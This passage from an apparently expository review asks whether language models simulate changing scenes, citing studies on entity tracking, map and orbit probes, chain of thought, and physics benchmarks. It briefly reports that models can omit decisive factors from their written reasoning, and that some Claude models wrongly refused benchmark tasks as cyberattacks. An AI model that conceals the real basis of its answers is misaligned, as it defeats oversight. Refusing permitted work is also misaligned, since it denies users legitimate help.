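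But nothing moves in this test. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) points out that linking an apple to a box is only a prerequisite for tracking the apple, and that earlier studies of the mechanism in full-size models left out changes of state. We therefore know much less about how such models update a scene than about how they look something up.

Language models' answers show that they can follow changes in a described scene. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) tested people and models on natural stories. Both made more mistakes as the situation became more complex. Larger models did better, and the largest were more accurate than people. An earlier study had found robust tracking only in large models trained on a lot of computer code, but the 2026 study found it in models with fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable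 numbers inside a network. The 2026 study suggests that the earlier tests were hard for reasons other than tracking.

Training a model to follow instructions improved its answers to direct questions about the story but not its implicit tracking, which suggests that implicit tracking comes from learning to predict text. Beating people at this tracking is weaker evidence of simulation than it sounds, because attention gives a model access to every earlier word, while a reader who doesn't look back relies on memory. Tracking what each character believes about the objects is even harder.

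### Good directions from a bad map

A network can store the current state correctly and still misrepresent how states connect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this with taxi rides in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real rides, worked out the shortest route for each, and trained a transformer on 2.9 million of these routes. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, with no map.

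The model seemed to have learned a street map anyway. On new pairs of start and destination, 97 percent of its routes were the shortest possible. Almost every turn it proposed was legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its internal activity 91 percent of the time. It did well on the tests, apart from changing the stored state, that had supported the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board.

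Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are heading for the same place, they have the same options from there. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes. This network did so only about 10 percent of the time.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the networks' directions. Their method added a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn using real ones. The maps still contained streets that ran east but were labelled "northwest", and others that would have needed a flyover to cross the streets below. Occasional errors don't explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

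The bad map caused failures once the network had to leave its planned route. The researchers forced detours by randomly replacing a small share of the network's chosen directions with other legal ones, then letting it continue from there. With no detours, 99 percent of its routes were valid. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each step, 69 percent were valid, and with a 10 percent chance, only 8 percent were.

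The choice of training data made a large difference. Another network, trained on 91 million random walks through the city instead of shortest routes, gave valid routes 97 percent of the time even when half its directions were detours. Its map was still incoherent, and it passed the same-corner test only half the time. Random data also worked better in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on the new tests and coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced a move on it.

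A likely reason is that random walks include every kind of wrong turn and what follows it, while shortest routes include none. Much ordinary writing also leaves out mistakes. A recipe, for example, lists the steps that work and seldom covers what happens if you add the eggs too early. But people also write accident reports and ask for help on forums, so a large language model's training data contains far more examples of mistakes and what followed them than the taxi network's did.

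The taxi networks had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained only on directions, so we can infer little from them about how well a current model knows Manhattan. They do show that legal moves and an accurate probe don't prove that a network has a coherent model of a place. Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in general language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it treated the same further clues as possible only 21 percent of the time. This line of work has not produced a comparable result for the models of late 2026.

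### Orbits without gravity

To move a scene forward, a model needs a transition rule as well as a state and a map. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could learn such a rule from planetary orbits. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, and it could continue an orbit accurately for many steps.

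Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

If the network had been using this law, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to report the force. The researchers gave it some true forces and trained it further to predict the rest. It predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly. They also had it predict forces for many other systems and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got a different formula each time, none of them close to Newton's. One included the mass of only one body and left out distance. The same search found the correct law when the researchers applied it to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

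Newton's law appears many times in the text that language models are trained on, so Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three of the leading models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. The results were mostly poor, but the instructions called the numbers "outcomes" without identifying them as forces. The models therefore failed to recognise where the law applied, which is different from not having learned it. The test also used only five solar systems per model, too few to support much more than that.

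*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original network missed the law partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones. The network learned only their rough order, and an inverse-square force is hard to compute without accurate distances.

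Liu and colleagues gave their network plain numbers instead, but it still learned something like Kepler's account of orbits, in which each planet follows an ellipse, rather than Newton's law. The network received 100 past positions as input. Probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. The network seemed to fit a curve through the past positions and then extend it.

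The force appeared when the researchers let the network see only the last two positions. Two are enough for Newton's method, because the difference between them gives the speed and the latest one gives the force. For a short time step Δt, approximately:

next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

They are not enough to fit an ellipse reliably. With this restriction, probes decoded the force with an R² of 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

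The network with the short view used a transition rule, and the one with the long view used something closer to a formula. The second method gave better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. Training a network to predict accurately can therefore push it away from simulation when another method works better. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the short-view network, which works from forces, would cope with situations unlike its training data. That would be the main reason to want such a network. Their remedy of shortening the view would be hard to apply to a language model, which needs a long view to follow a story.

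Neither orbit study rules out larger models learning physical laws from data. The second shows that fairly small design choices can decide which method a network learns. Measuring how accurately language models predict everyday physical events requires separate tests with real objects.

### What fits into one pass

When a transformer reads a text, every token goes through the same fixed stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to a token's representation, then processes the result. The network handles all the tokens in a layer at the same time, so a longer story requires more total computation but no more consecutive steps to produce the next word.

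Othello-GPT has too few layers to track a full game in the most obvious way, by updating the board one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take about as many layers as there are moves, and the model has eight layers while a game can last 60 moves. The model represents the current state of the board, but it must work out that state without replaying the game move by move.

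Whether this matters depends on what happens in the story. Suppose that there are five boxes, A to E, and that a ball starts in box A. If every sentence names the ball's new box, as in "Anna moved the ball to D", then only the last such sentence counts, and an attention head can look it up. The task is much harder if each sentence only says which two boxes swap their contents:

| Swap | Ball is now in |
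|---|---|
| A and B | B |
| B and D | D |
| A and C | D |
| D and E | E |
| A and E | A |
| A and C | C |

You can work out from the last swap that the ball is in C only if you know it was in A just before, which depends on the earlier swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such problems by how their updates work. In the easiest problems, facts never change. Problems are harder when each update states the new value outright, harder still when one part of the state can affect another in limited ways, and hardest when it can do so without restriction. Swaps among five or more boxes belong to the hardest group.

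A network with a fixed number of layers can still take a shortcut. It can work out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring swaps without knowing where the ball is, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. This reduces 64 swaps to a single rearrangement in six rounds, and about a thousand swaps in ten. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes language models that work in roughly this way. Some first compute whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which takes only a few layers however long the list is, and then work out the rest.

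This shortcut isn't a simulation by Ullman's definition. The combined effect of the third and fourth swaps is a rule for where an object in any of the boxes would end up, and it doesn't correspond to any place the ball was. A model that answers such a puzzle immediately and correctly may therefore have calculated the outcome without simulating it.

### What written reasoning adds

A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. After the first swap, it writes "the ball is in B". When it produces the next words, it goes through all its layers again with that sentence as part of its input, so it only has to apply the next swap to a known position and write down the result. This is the simulation loop, with the written text as the state and one round of reading and writing as the transition rule.

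*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes mathematically how much computational power a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps, based on how the number of steps compares with the length of the input, n.

A transformer can't solve the box puzzle for lists of every length without writing out steps. More generally, without them it can't simulate every finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to a table. It also can't always determine whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one point to another.

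The model gains very little if the number of steps it writes grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, or about ten steps for a thousand tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem where so few steps would help.

If the number of written steps grows in proportion to n, the model can imitate any finite-state machine, including the one that tracks the ball, by writing one state after each event. If the number of steps can grow as n², n³ or any other fixed power of n, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by such a power. The proof shows how a transformer could carry out one step of a simple computer for each token it writes. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites the related result that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would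 otherwise need proportionally more layers.

These theorems are easy to overinterpret. The negative results rest on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, and they concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't imply that a particular model must fail at 50 swaps. The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer. They show that suitable internal settings exist, but not that training will find them or that the model has learned the right transition rule.

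How much a model can do without writing out steps is also changing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design had the same effect. These findings don't contradict the theorems, since a better model may do more useful computation in each layer or find better shortcuts, and most everyday situations involve far fewer dependent events than a long list of swaps.

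Another way around the limit is to run the same layers several times before producing a word. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that do this, including the Ouro family, whose number of loops researchers can vary. Such a model could in principle update a scene many times without writing anything. Progress on both methods makes simulation harder to detect from outside. According to the same paper, models can already leave out of their written reasoning the factors that decided an answer, so a written list of states doesn't prove that the model relied on them. A better check is to change one of the written states and see whether the later ones change to match.

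### When small errors add up

A rollout also has to be accurate at every step. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent of one another, then the probability that it gets all n steps right is:

pⁿ

If a model gets each step right 98 percent of the time, its chance of getting 50 steps in a row right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. At 99.8 percent, the chance is about 0.90. With a tenth of the error rate, a model can take about ten times as many steps before it is equally likely to have made a mistake. This is why a modest improvement on single steps can look like a sudden new ability on long tasks.

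Independence between errors is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the model's 2 percent of errors all come from a few kinds of puzzle that it always misunderstands. It would then complete 98 percent of the long chains correctly, and retrying the other 2 percent would not help. Real models probably fall between these two cases, so it is risky to predict their accuracy on long chains from their accuracy on short ones.

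The formula also gives the chance that every step is right, which can be much lower than the chance that the final answer is right, because some errors stop mattering. If a model loses track of the ball and Anna puts it in D in the next sentence, the earlier mistake has no effect on the answer. Errors can also disappear in physical systems. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom even if you were wrong about where it started, though in chaotic systems small errors grow.

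A model can also correct its own errors. Suppose it checks each of its 50 steps against the story and repairs nine out of ten errors. Its error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent per step, and its chance of completing all 50 steps without an error rises from 0.36 to 0.90. This works for the ball and boxes because the story contains everything needed to check a step.

Training can also make a network more robust to its own errors. When Liu and colleagues first trained their orbit network on plain numbers, its early predictions were only slightly off, but the errors built up until the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They then added a little random noise to the past positions during training, while still training the network to predict the correct next position. The network learned to predict well from slightly wrong past positions, and its orbits stayed close to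 the true ones. A moderate amount of noise worked best, because errors still built up with too little and too much hid the orbit.

Both kinds of correction require a reliable reference. Liu and colleagues had the true orbits to train on, and the box puzzle includes a list of swaps. Someone who asks a model what will happen when a shelf of glasses tips over usually has neither, and rereading the description won't show how slippery the shelf is.

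## Predicting physical events from a description

To properly score a language model's prediction of what will happen when a particular shelf of glasses tips over, you would have to tip the shelf. Researchers therefore test models on systems whose behaviour they can work out in advance, such as pulleys or objects in a simulated house. A high score is evidence of simulation only if recall or a simple rule could not have produced it. Models can also score low because they misread the scene, in which case the score isn't evidence against simulation.

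### Pulleys written as code

A pulley system lets you lift a heavy weight with less force, but you have to pull more rope. Its mechanical advantage is the distance you pull divided by the distance the weight rises.

Suppose you tie one end of a rope to the ceiling. You run the rope down under a pulley that carries the weight, back up over a pulley fixed to the ceiling, and down to your hand. If you pull 2 metres of rope, the two stretches that hold up the weight must together become 2 metres shorter. Each loses 1 metre, so the weight rises 1 metre and the mechanical advantage is 2. Without friction, the work you do equals the work done on the weight:

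force × 2 metres = weight × 1 metre

A weight of 100 newtons, roughly a 10-kilogram sack, therefore takes 50 newtons to lift.

If the rope then runs over another ceiling pulley before it reaches your hand, you pull in a different direction, but the same two stretches of rope hold up the weight, so the mechanical advantage is still 2. Someone who estimates it by counting pulleys will be right about the first system but will answer 3 for the second.

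Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on systems like these. The models received the drawing commands for each diagram instead of a picture. The commands gave the position of every rope and pulley, and the models had to work out what was connected to what. They could reason in writing before answering.

In the first study, the models estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 diagrams with true values from 1 to 5. Robertson and Wolff added pulleys that only redirect the rope, as in the example above, scattered loose parts around the diagrams, and varied irrelevant features such as the height of the ceiling. The models gave the exact answer between 23.1 and 26.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing among the five values. Their estimates tended to rise with the true value, but the number of pulleys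 predicted the estimates best. Once Robertson and Wolff accounted for pulleys and other features, a higher true value went with a higher estimate only for GPT-4o. The models mostly ignored irrelevant features and seemed to count only the pulleys that weren't loose, which is a sensible rule of thumb but doesn't require simulation.

In the second study, the models compared each of 30 working systems with a jumble of the same parts in random positions, and chose which had the greater mechanical advantage. They chose the working system 80.7 percent of the time on average, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but their explanations were often wrong. GPT-4 chose one system correctly but gave as its reason that it had "more pulleys and a longer path for the rope", although both systems had three pulleys and the length of the rope is irrelevant. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models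 represented more about the systems than they put into words. A jumble may also just be easy to spot, because randomly placed ropes tend to miss the pulleys.

The third study removed that clue. The useless systems now looked properly connected, but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. For example, the weight could hang from the ceiling on its own rope, while the rope you pull ran through pulleys that didn't carry the weight. GPT-4o chose the working system 55.3 percent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 46.3 percent, for an average of 50.8 percent. GPT-4o's small lead over chance was probably luck, because when the researchers swapped the left and right systems, it was no more likely to choose correctly on the pairs it had got right before than on the others.

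A model could pass this last test without simulating anything, by tracing the rope from the hand and checking whether it connects to the weight. This makes the failure more informative, because a model without correct information about what pulls on what can't simulate the system correctly either. But the models had to extract this information from coordinates, and they might have done better with a description in ordinary sentences.

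### Newer models and more complicated machines

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the pulley studies on 2026 models. The closest later test is *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026), which contains 1,120 questions about 18 electrical, mechanical and thermal systems. The questions use qualitative physics, which describes quantities in coarse terms such as rising or falling instead of exact numbers. Each question states the system's parts and laws, and the model must then determine, for example, whether a described series of events could happen or whether one change must follow another. A program scores the answers by working out every behaviour the laws allow.

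Accuracy without tools rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-4.1 to 32.2 percent for o3 and 60.9 percent for GPT-5.5 in little more than a year. GPT-5.5 still fell from 76.1 percent on the simplest group of questions to 38.0 percent on the most complex. Across the nine models tested, the decline remained after Gusicuma and Freitas accounted for the length of the questions and answers.

Growing difficulty is not clear evidence that the models worked through the behaviour step by step, although you would expect it if they did. The measure of complexity differs between types of question, and for some it counts the facts in the question rather than the steps in a process. Many questions also ask about every possible course of events, so a model could simulate one likely course quite well and still fail. In one question, the system could change in 3,888 different ways.

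Models have caught up with people on shorter everyday problems in text. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of reasoning about space, time and social situations, and it includes trick questions. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4 percent in late 2025. Tabbit now lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 percent. These scores are good evidence that the best models are no longer misled by most such tricks, but much weaker evidence of simulation, because the answer to a trick question is often obvious once one notices a single detail.

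### Shapes assembled in the mind

If you imagine a capital D turned a quarter-turn to the left, so that its flat side is at the bottom, with a capital J attached to the middle of that side, the result looks like an umbrella. The psychologists Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah used puzzles like this in 1989 to study mental imagery.

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) combined 12 of the original puzzles with 48 new ones. They gave the puzzles to language models as text and to 100 people as audio recordings, and asked the people not to draw. The two researchers and other people then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted a picture of the intended shape.

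People averaged 2.85, GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65. Older and cheaper models mostly did worse than people, and the open model Qwen 3 averaged only 1.58. Written reasoning made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 2.04 at its lowest reasoning setting, well below the human average. When o3 had to generate a picture at each step, its average fell from 3.13 to 2.77, perhaps because image generators often combine shapes incorrectly.

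The models with the best scores probably didn't recall the answers, because most of the puzzles were new and no model solved all of the published ones. To solve a puzzle, a model has to keep track of a shape through several changes and then identify the result. If it follows the changes in order, each intermediate shape is one that a person with a pencil would draw, which comes close to Ullman's definition of simulation. But the puzzles don't test whether a model can predict how the world behaves, because the instructions state every change, whereas with a pulley system the model has to work out what moves next.

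McCarty and Morales suggest that language alone may be enough for such tasks. One of their human participants reported having no mental imagery and still got the fifth-highest score. The models' results don't settle whether language is enough, however, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also trained on images.

Image training may matter even when a puzzle is pure text. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that handles both images and text, on written puzzles about rotating objects and folding paper. When the researchers disabled part of the network, its score fell from 78 to 23 percent on the easier rotation puzzles and from 89 to 50 percent on the easier folding puzzles. Some of the drop came from answers the model failed to finish, so these figures overstate how much spatial ability it lost.

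### A room seen from the other side

A written description of a room often assumes one point of view. If a lamp is to the left of a sofa as you enter, it is to the right of the sofa for someone facing you from the opposite wall. You can work this out by imagining yourself at that wall, or by applying the rule that left and right swap when you face the other way. The rule is harder to use when the new viewpoint is at an odd angle or several objects are involved.

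*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes such changes of viewpoint in MentalMap, a six-level test built from 100 simulated houses and written in eight languages. The first three levels cover facts that the text states or nearly states, such as what is in a cupboard. The fourth covers other viewpoints, the fifth covers the state of the house after one or more actions, and the sixth requires the model to write out a structured map of the scene.

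The test covered thirteen models, most of them small or mid-sized. Whenever a model got more than 40 percent of the simplest questions right in a given language, it did less than half as well on viewpoint questions in that language. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, fell from about 89 percent to about 23 percent in English. Scores partly recovered on the last two levels. GPT-4o averaged 29.3 percent on viewpoints across the eight languages, 40.1 percent on the effects of actions and 74.4 percent on maps, where answers could earn partial credit. Models can therefore be better at following a change in a room than at imagining it from another position.

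People also did badly. Pan and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each of the eight languages, who had only the text and could not take notes. They got none of the viewpoint questions right and about 41 percent of the action questions, almost the same as GPT-4o. Pan and colleagues conclude that the questions are hard because people working from text alone must hold too much in memory.

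This is a reason not to treat every failure by a model as a sign that it lacks an ability people have. The human result needs some caution, because the groups were tiny and skipped questions counted as wrong, so a score of zero may partly reflect people giving up. If memory explains these failures, models should also do better when they can write down intermediate steps, but the evidence is mixed. Written reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's viewpoint score by 32 percentage points but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, by 16. Pan and colleagues plan to test people and models with notes, and predict that the average viewpoint score will rise from about 14 percent to between 35 and 50 percent.

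### Effects that nobody mentions

Tests of language models as simulators suggest that indirect effects are especially hard for them to predict. For example, a model told only that a shelf tips over has to work out that every glass on it moves too.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 could simulate 31 text games about everyday objects and simple science. GPT-4 received a list of every object and its properties, the player's action and usually the game's rules, and had to produce the updated list. When an action or the game's own rules changed something, GPT-4 got the new state right at most 59.9 percent of the time. At that accuracy per step, it would get fewer than 1 in 100 ten-step runs completely right.

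GPT-4 predicted the direct effects of a player's action more accurately than the changes that the game world then produces by itself. If a player turns on the tap above a sink that has a cup in it, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the change that follows is that the cup fills with water. GPT-4 predicted direct effects correctly up to 77.1 percent of the time, and the other changes at most 49.7 percent of the time. It also made many mistakes with properties that require arithmetic, such as temperature. Four of the researchers answered questions from the five games on which GPT-4 did worst and averaged 80 percent, compared with GPT-4's 49 percent.

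This test is closer to simulation than most because the model must complete one full turn of the simulation loop. But the prompt often contained the transition rule, so GPT-4 did not have to supply it from its own knowledge. Without the rules, it correctly predicted only 24.4 percent of the changes that happen in the simulated world on their own.

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026), a harder test of the same kind, evaluated 20 models on 1,632 tasks involving software, games, mathematics and dialogue. The tasks often depend on something that happened dozens of turns earlier. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 49.57 percent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.13 percent. These scores cannot be compared with GPT-4's because the tasks differ too much from the text games.

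The models again did worst on indirect effects. Their average score was 43.5 percent when the action changed nothing, but only 5.1 percent when it changed something not named in the action. In a library database, for instance, deleting a member might also release every book the member had reserved. GPT-6 Astra was much better at this than the other 19 models. On 952 tasks that combined indirect effects with a long history, it scored 33.5 percent, while their median was 2.2 percent.

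The two difficulties occurred together so often that it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Four Claude models also refused many of the tasks, apparently because safeguards mistook the tasks for cyberattacks, and these refusals counted as failures. GlobeBench therefore understates what those four models can do, but refusals don't explain why the other models also struggled. Models might do better at predicting what happens to a shelf of glasses, since gravity may be more familiar to them than a database's hidden rules.

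Someone who only reads a model's replies may not notice that it has lost track of the state. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gave separate scores for the message a simulated environment returns and the change in its state. In cases where something changed, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off got the message right 75.7 percent of the time but the new state right only 22.7 percent of the time. Such an error might become visible only when a later answer depended on it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text simulators, describes a similar problem in models that operate computers. These models identify the next state fairly reliably but do much worse when they have to plan a whole procedure.

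### Failing to see and failing to simulate

Many tests of physical reasoning use pictures. A model shown a diagram of gears has to work out which gears touch and which way the first one turns before it can simulate their motion. If it overlooks a gear, it will get the wrong answer even with a perfect rule for how gears turn each other. If it sees every gear and still gets the last one's direction wrong, either the rule is wrong or the model is misapplying it. Describing the same gears in words can distinguish these failures. A model that fails with the diagram but succeeds with the description can predict the motion but had trouble seeing the gears.

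Early tests with pictures did not separate the two well. In *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 26 models that take images on 155 tasks about gears, liquids, levers and other mechanical topics. The models did worse than nine college students in every area. Larger models did better overall, but size made almost no difference on gears and liquids. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the capacity for mental simulation.

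The gear results are weak support for this, because the rule that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions is enough to predict which way each one turns. A model that fails despite knowing the rule may have misread the diagram. The largest models did well on pulleys, and Sun and colleagues think this could be because pulley problems are common in teaching materials.

Newer models score higher on related picture tests. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), GPT-4o correctly answered 54.8 percent of the questions about balancing levers, and GPT-5 correctly answered 76.2 percent. On questions about an object's centre of mass, their scores were 37.5 and 70.0 percent. These scores don't show whether GPT-5 was better at seeing the objects or at predicting what they would do.

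Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, tried to separate perception from prediction in models of GPT-4o's generation. They asked the models what was in a simulated scene and what would happen next, then looked only at the scenes the models had described correctly. Accuracy at predicting how objects would slide or drop was less than 4 percentage points higher on these scenes than on all scenes, and accuracy on collisions was slightly lower. These models apparently had trouble with prediction as well as perception. However, the models had to choose the outcome from a set of pictures, so some may have predicted it correctly but failed to recognise it.

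In late 2026, visual perception is the larger problem for AI models on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 such questions, 58 percent of which included an image. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. An AI model that sorted the wrong answers by cause attributed 73 percent of them to visual perception, and a second AI model attributed 72 percent. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects.

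Extra reasoning did little to reduce these mistakes. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1 percent with little reasoning and 97.5 percent with a lot. On visual questions, its score rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule more carefully or follow a process for more steps, but it can't easily recover a detail that the model missed in the image.

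People showed the opposite pattern on a larger set of candidate questions, scoring highest on the visual ones, at 84 percent, and lowest on mathematics and rule-following, at 76 percent. The 18 models averaged 83 percent on visual questions and 98 percent on mathematics and rule-following. A picture puzzle that looks trivial to a person can therefore be a poor test of whether a model can simulate.

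The gap was even larger in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include counting the separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, while GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models from the first half of 2026, scored 10.6 percent. A model with this weakness could fail a visual gear puzzle even if it could simulate gears perfectly.

Prediction may still be a problem. Humanity's First Exam has only 16 questions about basic physics and 24 about tracking moving objects. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgments about images, attributes 53 percent of failures to perception and 41 percent to inferring things that the image does not show. Failures of simulation would mostly be in the second group.

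*Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers showed GPT-5.5 four computer-generated scenes with ramps, including one with walls of jelly and one with a cup of water, and asked how the objects would move and where they would end up. When the prompt gave little context, the model sometimes misunderstood the set-up. With more context, it could name the relevant physical effects but still did not consistently predict the outcome. Some answers correctly said that two jelly walls would slide, while others said they would topple over. The model often answered that the cup might tip and spill, when in fact it did spill.

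A cup tips if the push exceeds a threshold, which depends on the cup's shape, its weight and how much it grips the surface. A model can describe this relationship correctly and still fail to predict whether a particular push will tip the cup. That prediction requires numerical values for the push and these factors, and a reliable way to calculate with them, such as a physics engine.

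## Writing and running a simulator instead of imagining the outcome

A language model that can write code can turn the description into a program, run it and read off the result, instead of working out the outcome in its own network. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as building a simulation of the world for later use, whereas other models simulate the world themselves. Language models often lose track of the state, but a computer can apply a transition rule thousands of times without doing so, which leaves writing the right program as the hard part.

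### A ball rolls off a table

Suppose someone tells a model that a ball rolls off a table, and asks how far from the table it lands. The model first has to choose the objects and laws. A simple choice is to treat the ball as a point and include gravity but no air. With a table of height h and a ball that leaves the edge at speed v:

distance = v × √(2h/g)

This is accurate enough for a marble but badly wrong for a balloon, and the description doesn't say what kind of ball it is.

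Next, the model has to fill in the missing quantities. The description contains no numbers at all, but some matter much more than others:

| Missing quantity | What a model could assume | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the table | About 75 cm, a common height | An error of 5 cm changes the distance by about 3 percent |
| Speed at the edge | Perhaps 0.5 to 2 metres per second | The ball lands anywhere from 20 to 78 cm away |
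| Mass of the ball | Anything from a marble to a bowling ball | None, if air makes little difference |
| Bounciness of ball and floor | Depends on the materials | None on where it first lands, but a large effect on where it stops |

The third step is to run the program. It may crash, or its time steps may be so long that the ball sinks into the floor before the program detects the impact. A very detailed simulation, such as one of every atom in the table, would take far too much computation.

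Finally, the model has to interpret the result. If the program measures the ball's position from the corner of the room, for example, the model must convert it into a distance from the table. It should also check that the result makes sense. A careful model would run the program with many speeds for the ball and answer that it probably lands between 20 and 80 centimetres away. That range is wide because the description is vague, and a better physics engine wouldn't narrow it.

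### Giving a model the engine's answer

*Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early system of this kind, along with 39 types of question about basic mechanics, such as which of two sleds speeds up faster if one is heavier and someone pulls both equally hard. A small language model turned each question into a scene for MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. The engine ran the scene, and a program added the result to the question as a hint, for example that two baseballs take the same time to hit the ground.

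The hints raised the accuracy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, from 24.0 to 51.9 percent. When the prompt included five worked examples, they raised it from 38.2 to 84.2 percent. With deliberately wrong hints, accuracy was only 24.6 percent without the examples and 39.6 percent with them. The improvement therefore depended on the simulation being right.

These results are weak evidence of whether a model can set up a new situation. The small model had trained on 200,000 pairs of questions and scenes, which the researchers generated from templates for the same 39 types. The hints also came close to stating the answer. When a question gave no quantities, the system replaced "greater" with 10 for one object and 1 for the other. These invented numbers are good enough to tell which sled speeds up faster, because any two masses in the right order give the same answer, but they would be useless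 for predicting where a ball lands.

### Experimenting inside the simulator

In a newer test, models have to find the missing quantities themselves. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models in 105 MuJoCo scenes and gives them 26 tools for pushing objects, moving time forward, reading speeds or adding objects. In one scene, a model has to identify a hollow sphere by how it rolls. The models get 5, 10, 15 or 20 turns to reach an answer.

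Scores ranged from 25 to 67 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 29.5 percent with 5 turns to 66.7 percent with 20, but GPT-5.5 stayed at about 50 percent however many turns it had. The hardest group of scenes involved only one physical concept each but required a series of experiments, each depending on the last, such as tilting a ramp a little further until a block slides. GPT-5.5 did best on these, with 36.7 percent. In one such scene, DeepSeek R1 never tilted the ramp and instead calculated the friction from the slope it already had.

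Some of the most useful failures came from scenes that didn't match their descriptions. GPT-5.5 had to calculate the rotational energy of a 2-kilogram disk, but the simulator had derived a mass of 3.14 kilograms from the disk's shape and density. GPT-5.5 used the simulator's mass and got the wrong answer. In another scene, Kimi K2.5 pushed two blocks equally hard. The low-friction block moved 10 centimetres and the high-friction block moved 4 metres, because someone had set the friction incorrectly in the scene file. Kimi K2.5 wrote that this contradicted physics but still gave the simulator's result as its answer. A model that writes its own scenes can easily make similar mistakes, and there will be no answer key to reveal them.

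The scores probably understate the models' knowledge of physics. One model correctly worked out which of two ropes was under more tension but lost the point because the answer key listed the weight on the rope instead. Raw simulator output can also be hard for a language model to use. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) found that models reasoned better about physics when the output included labels for its patterns.

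### Learning from simulated problems

A simulator can also help a model that later has to answer without one. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) first tried having language models write their own simulations, but the code often failed to run or got the physics wrong. In a later test, an AI agent wrote raw MuJoCo scenes for three competition problems and got one right. When it could build the scenes from ready-made parts, such as blocks and pulleys, it got all three right after minor corrections. Three problems are too few to tell how well current models would do.

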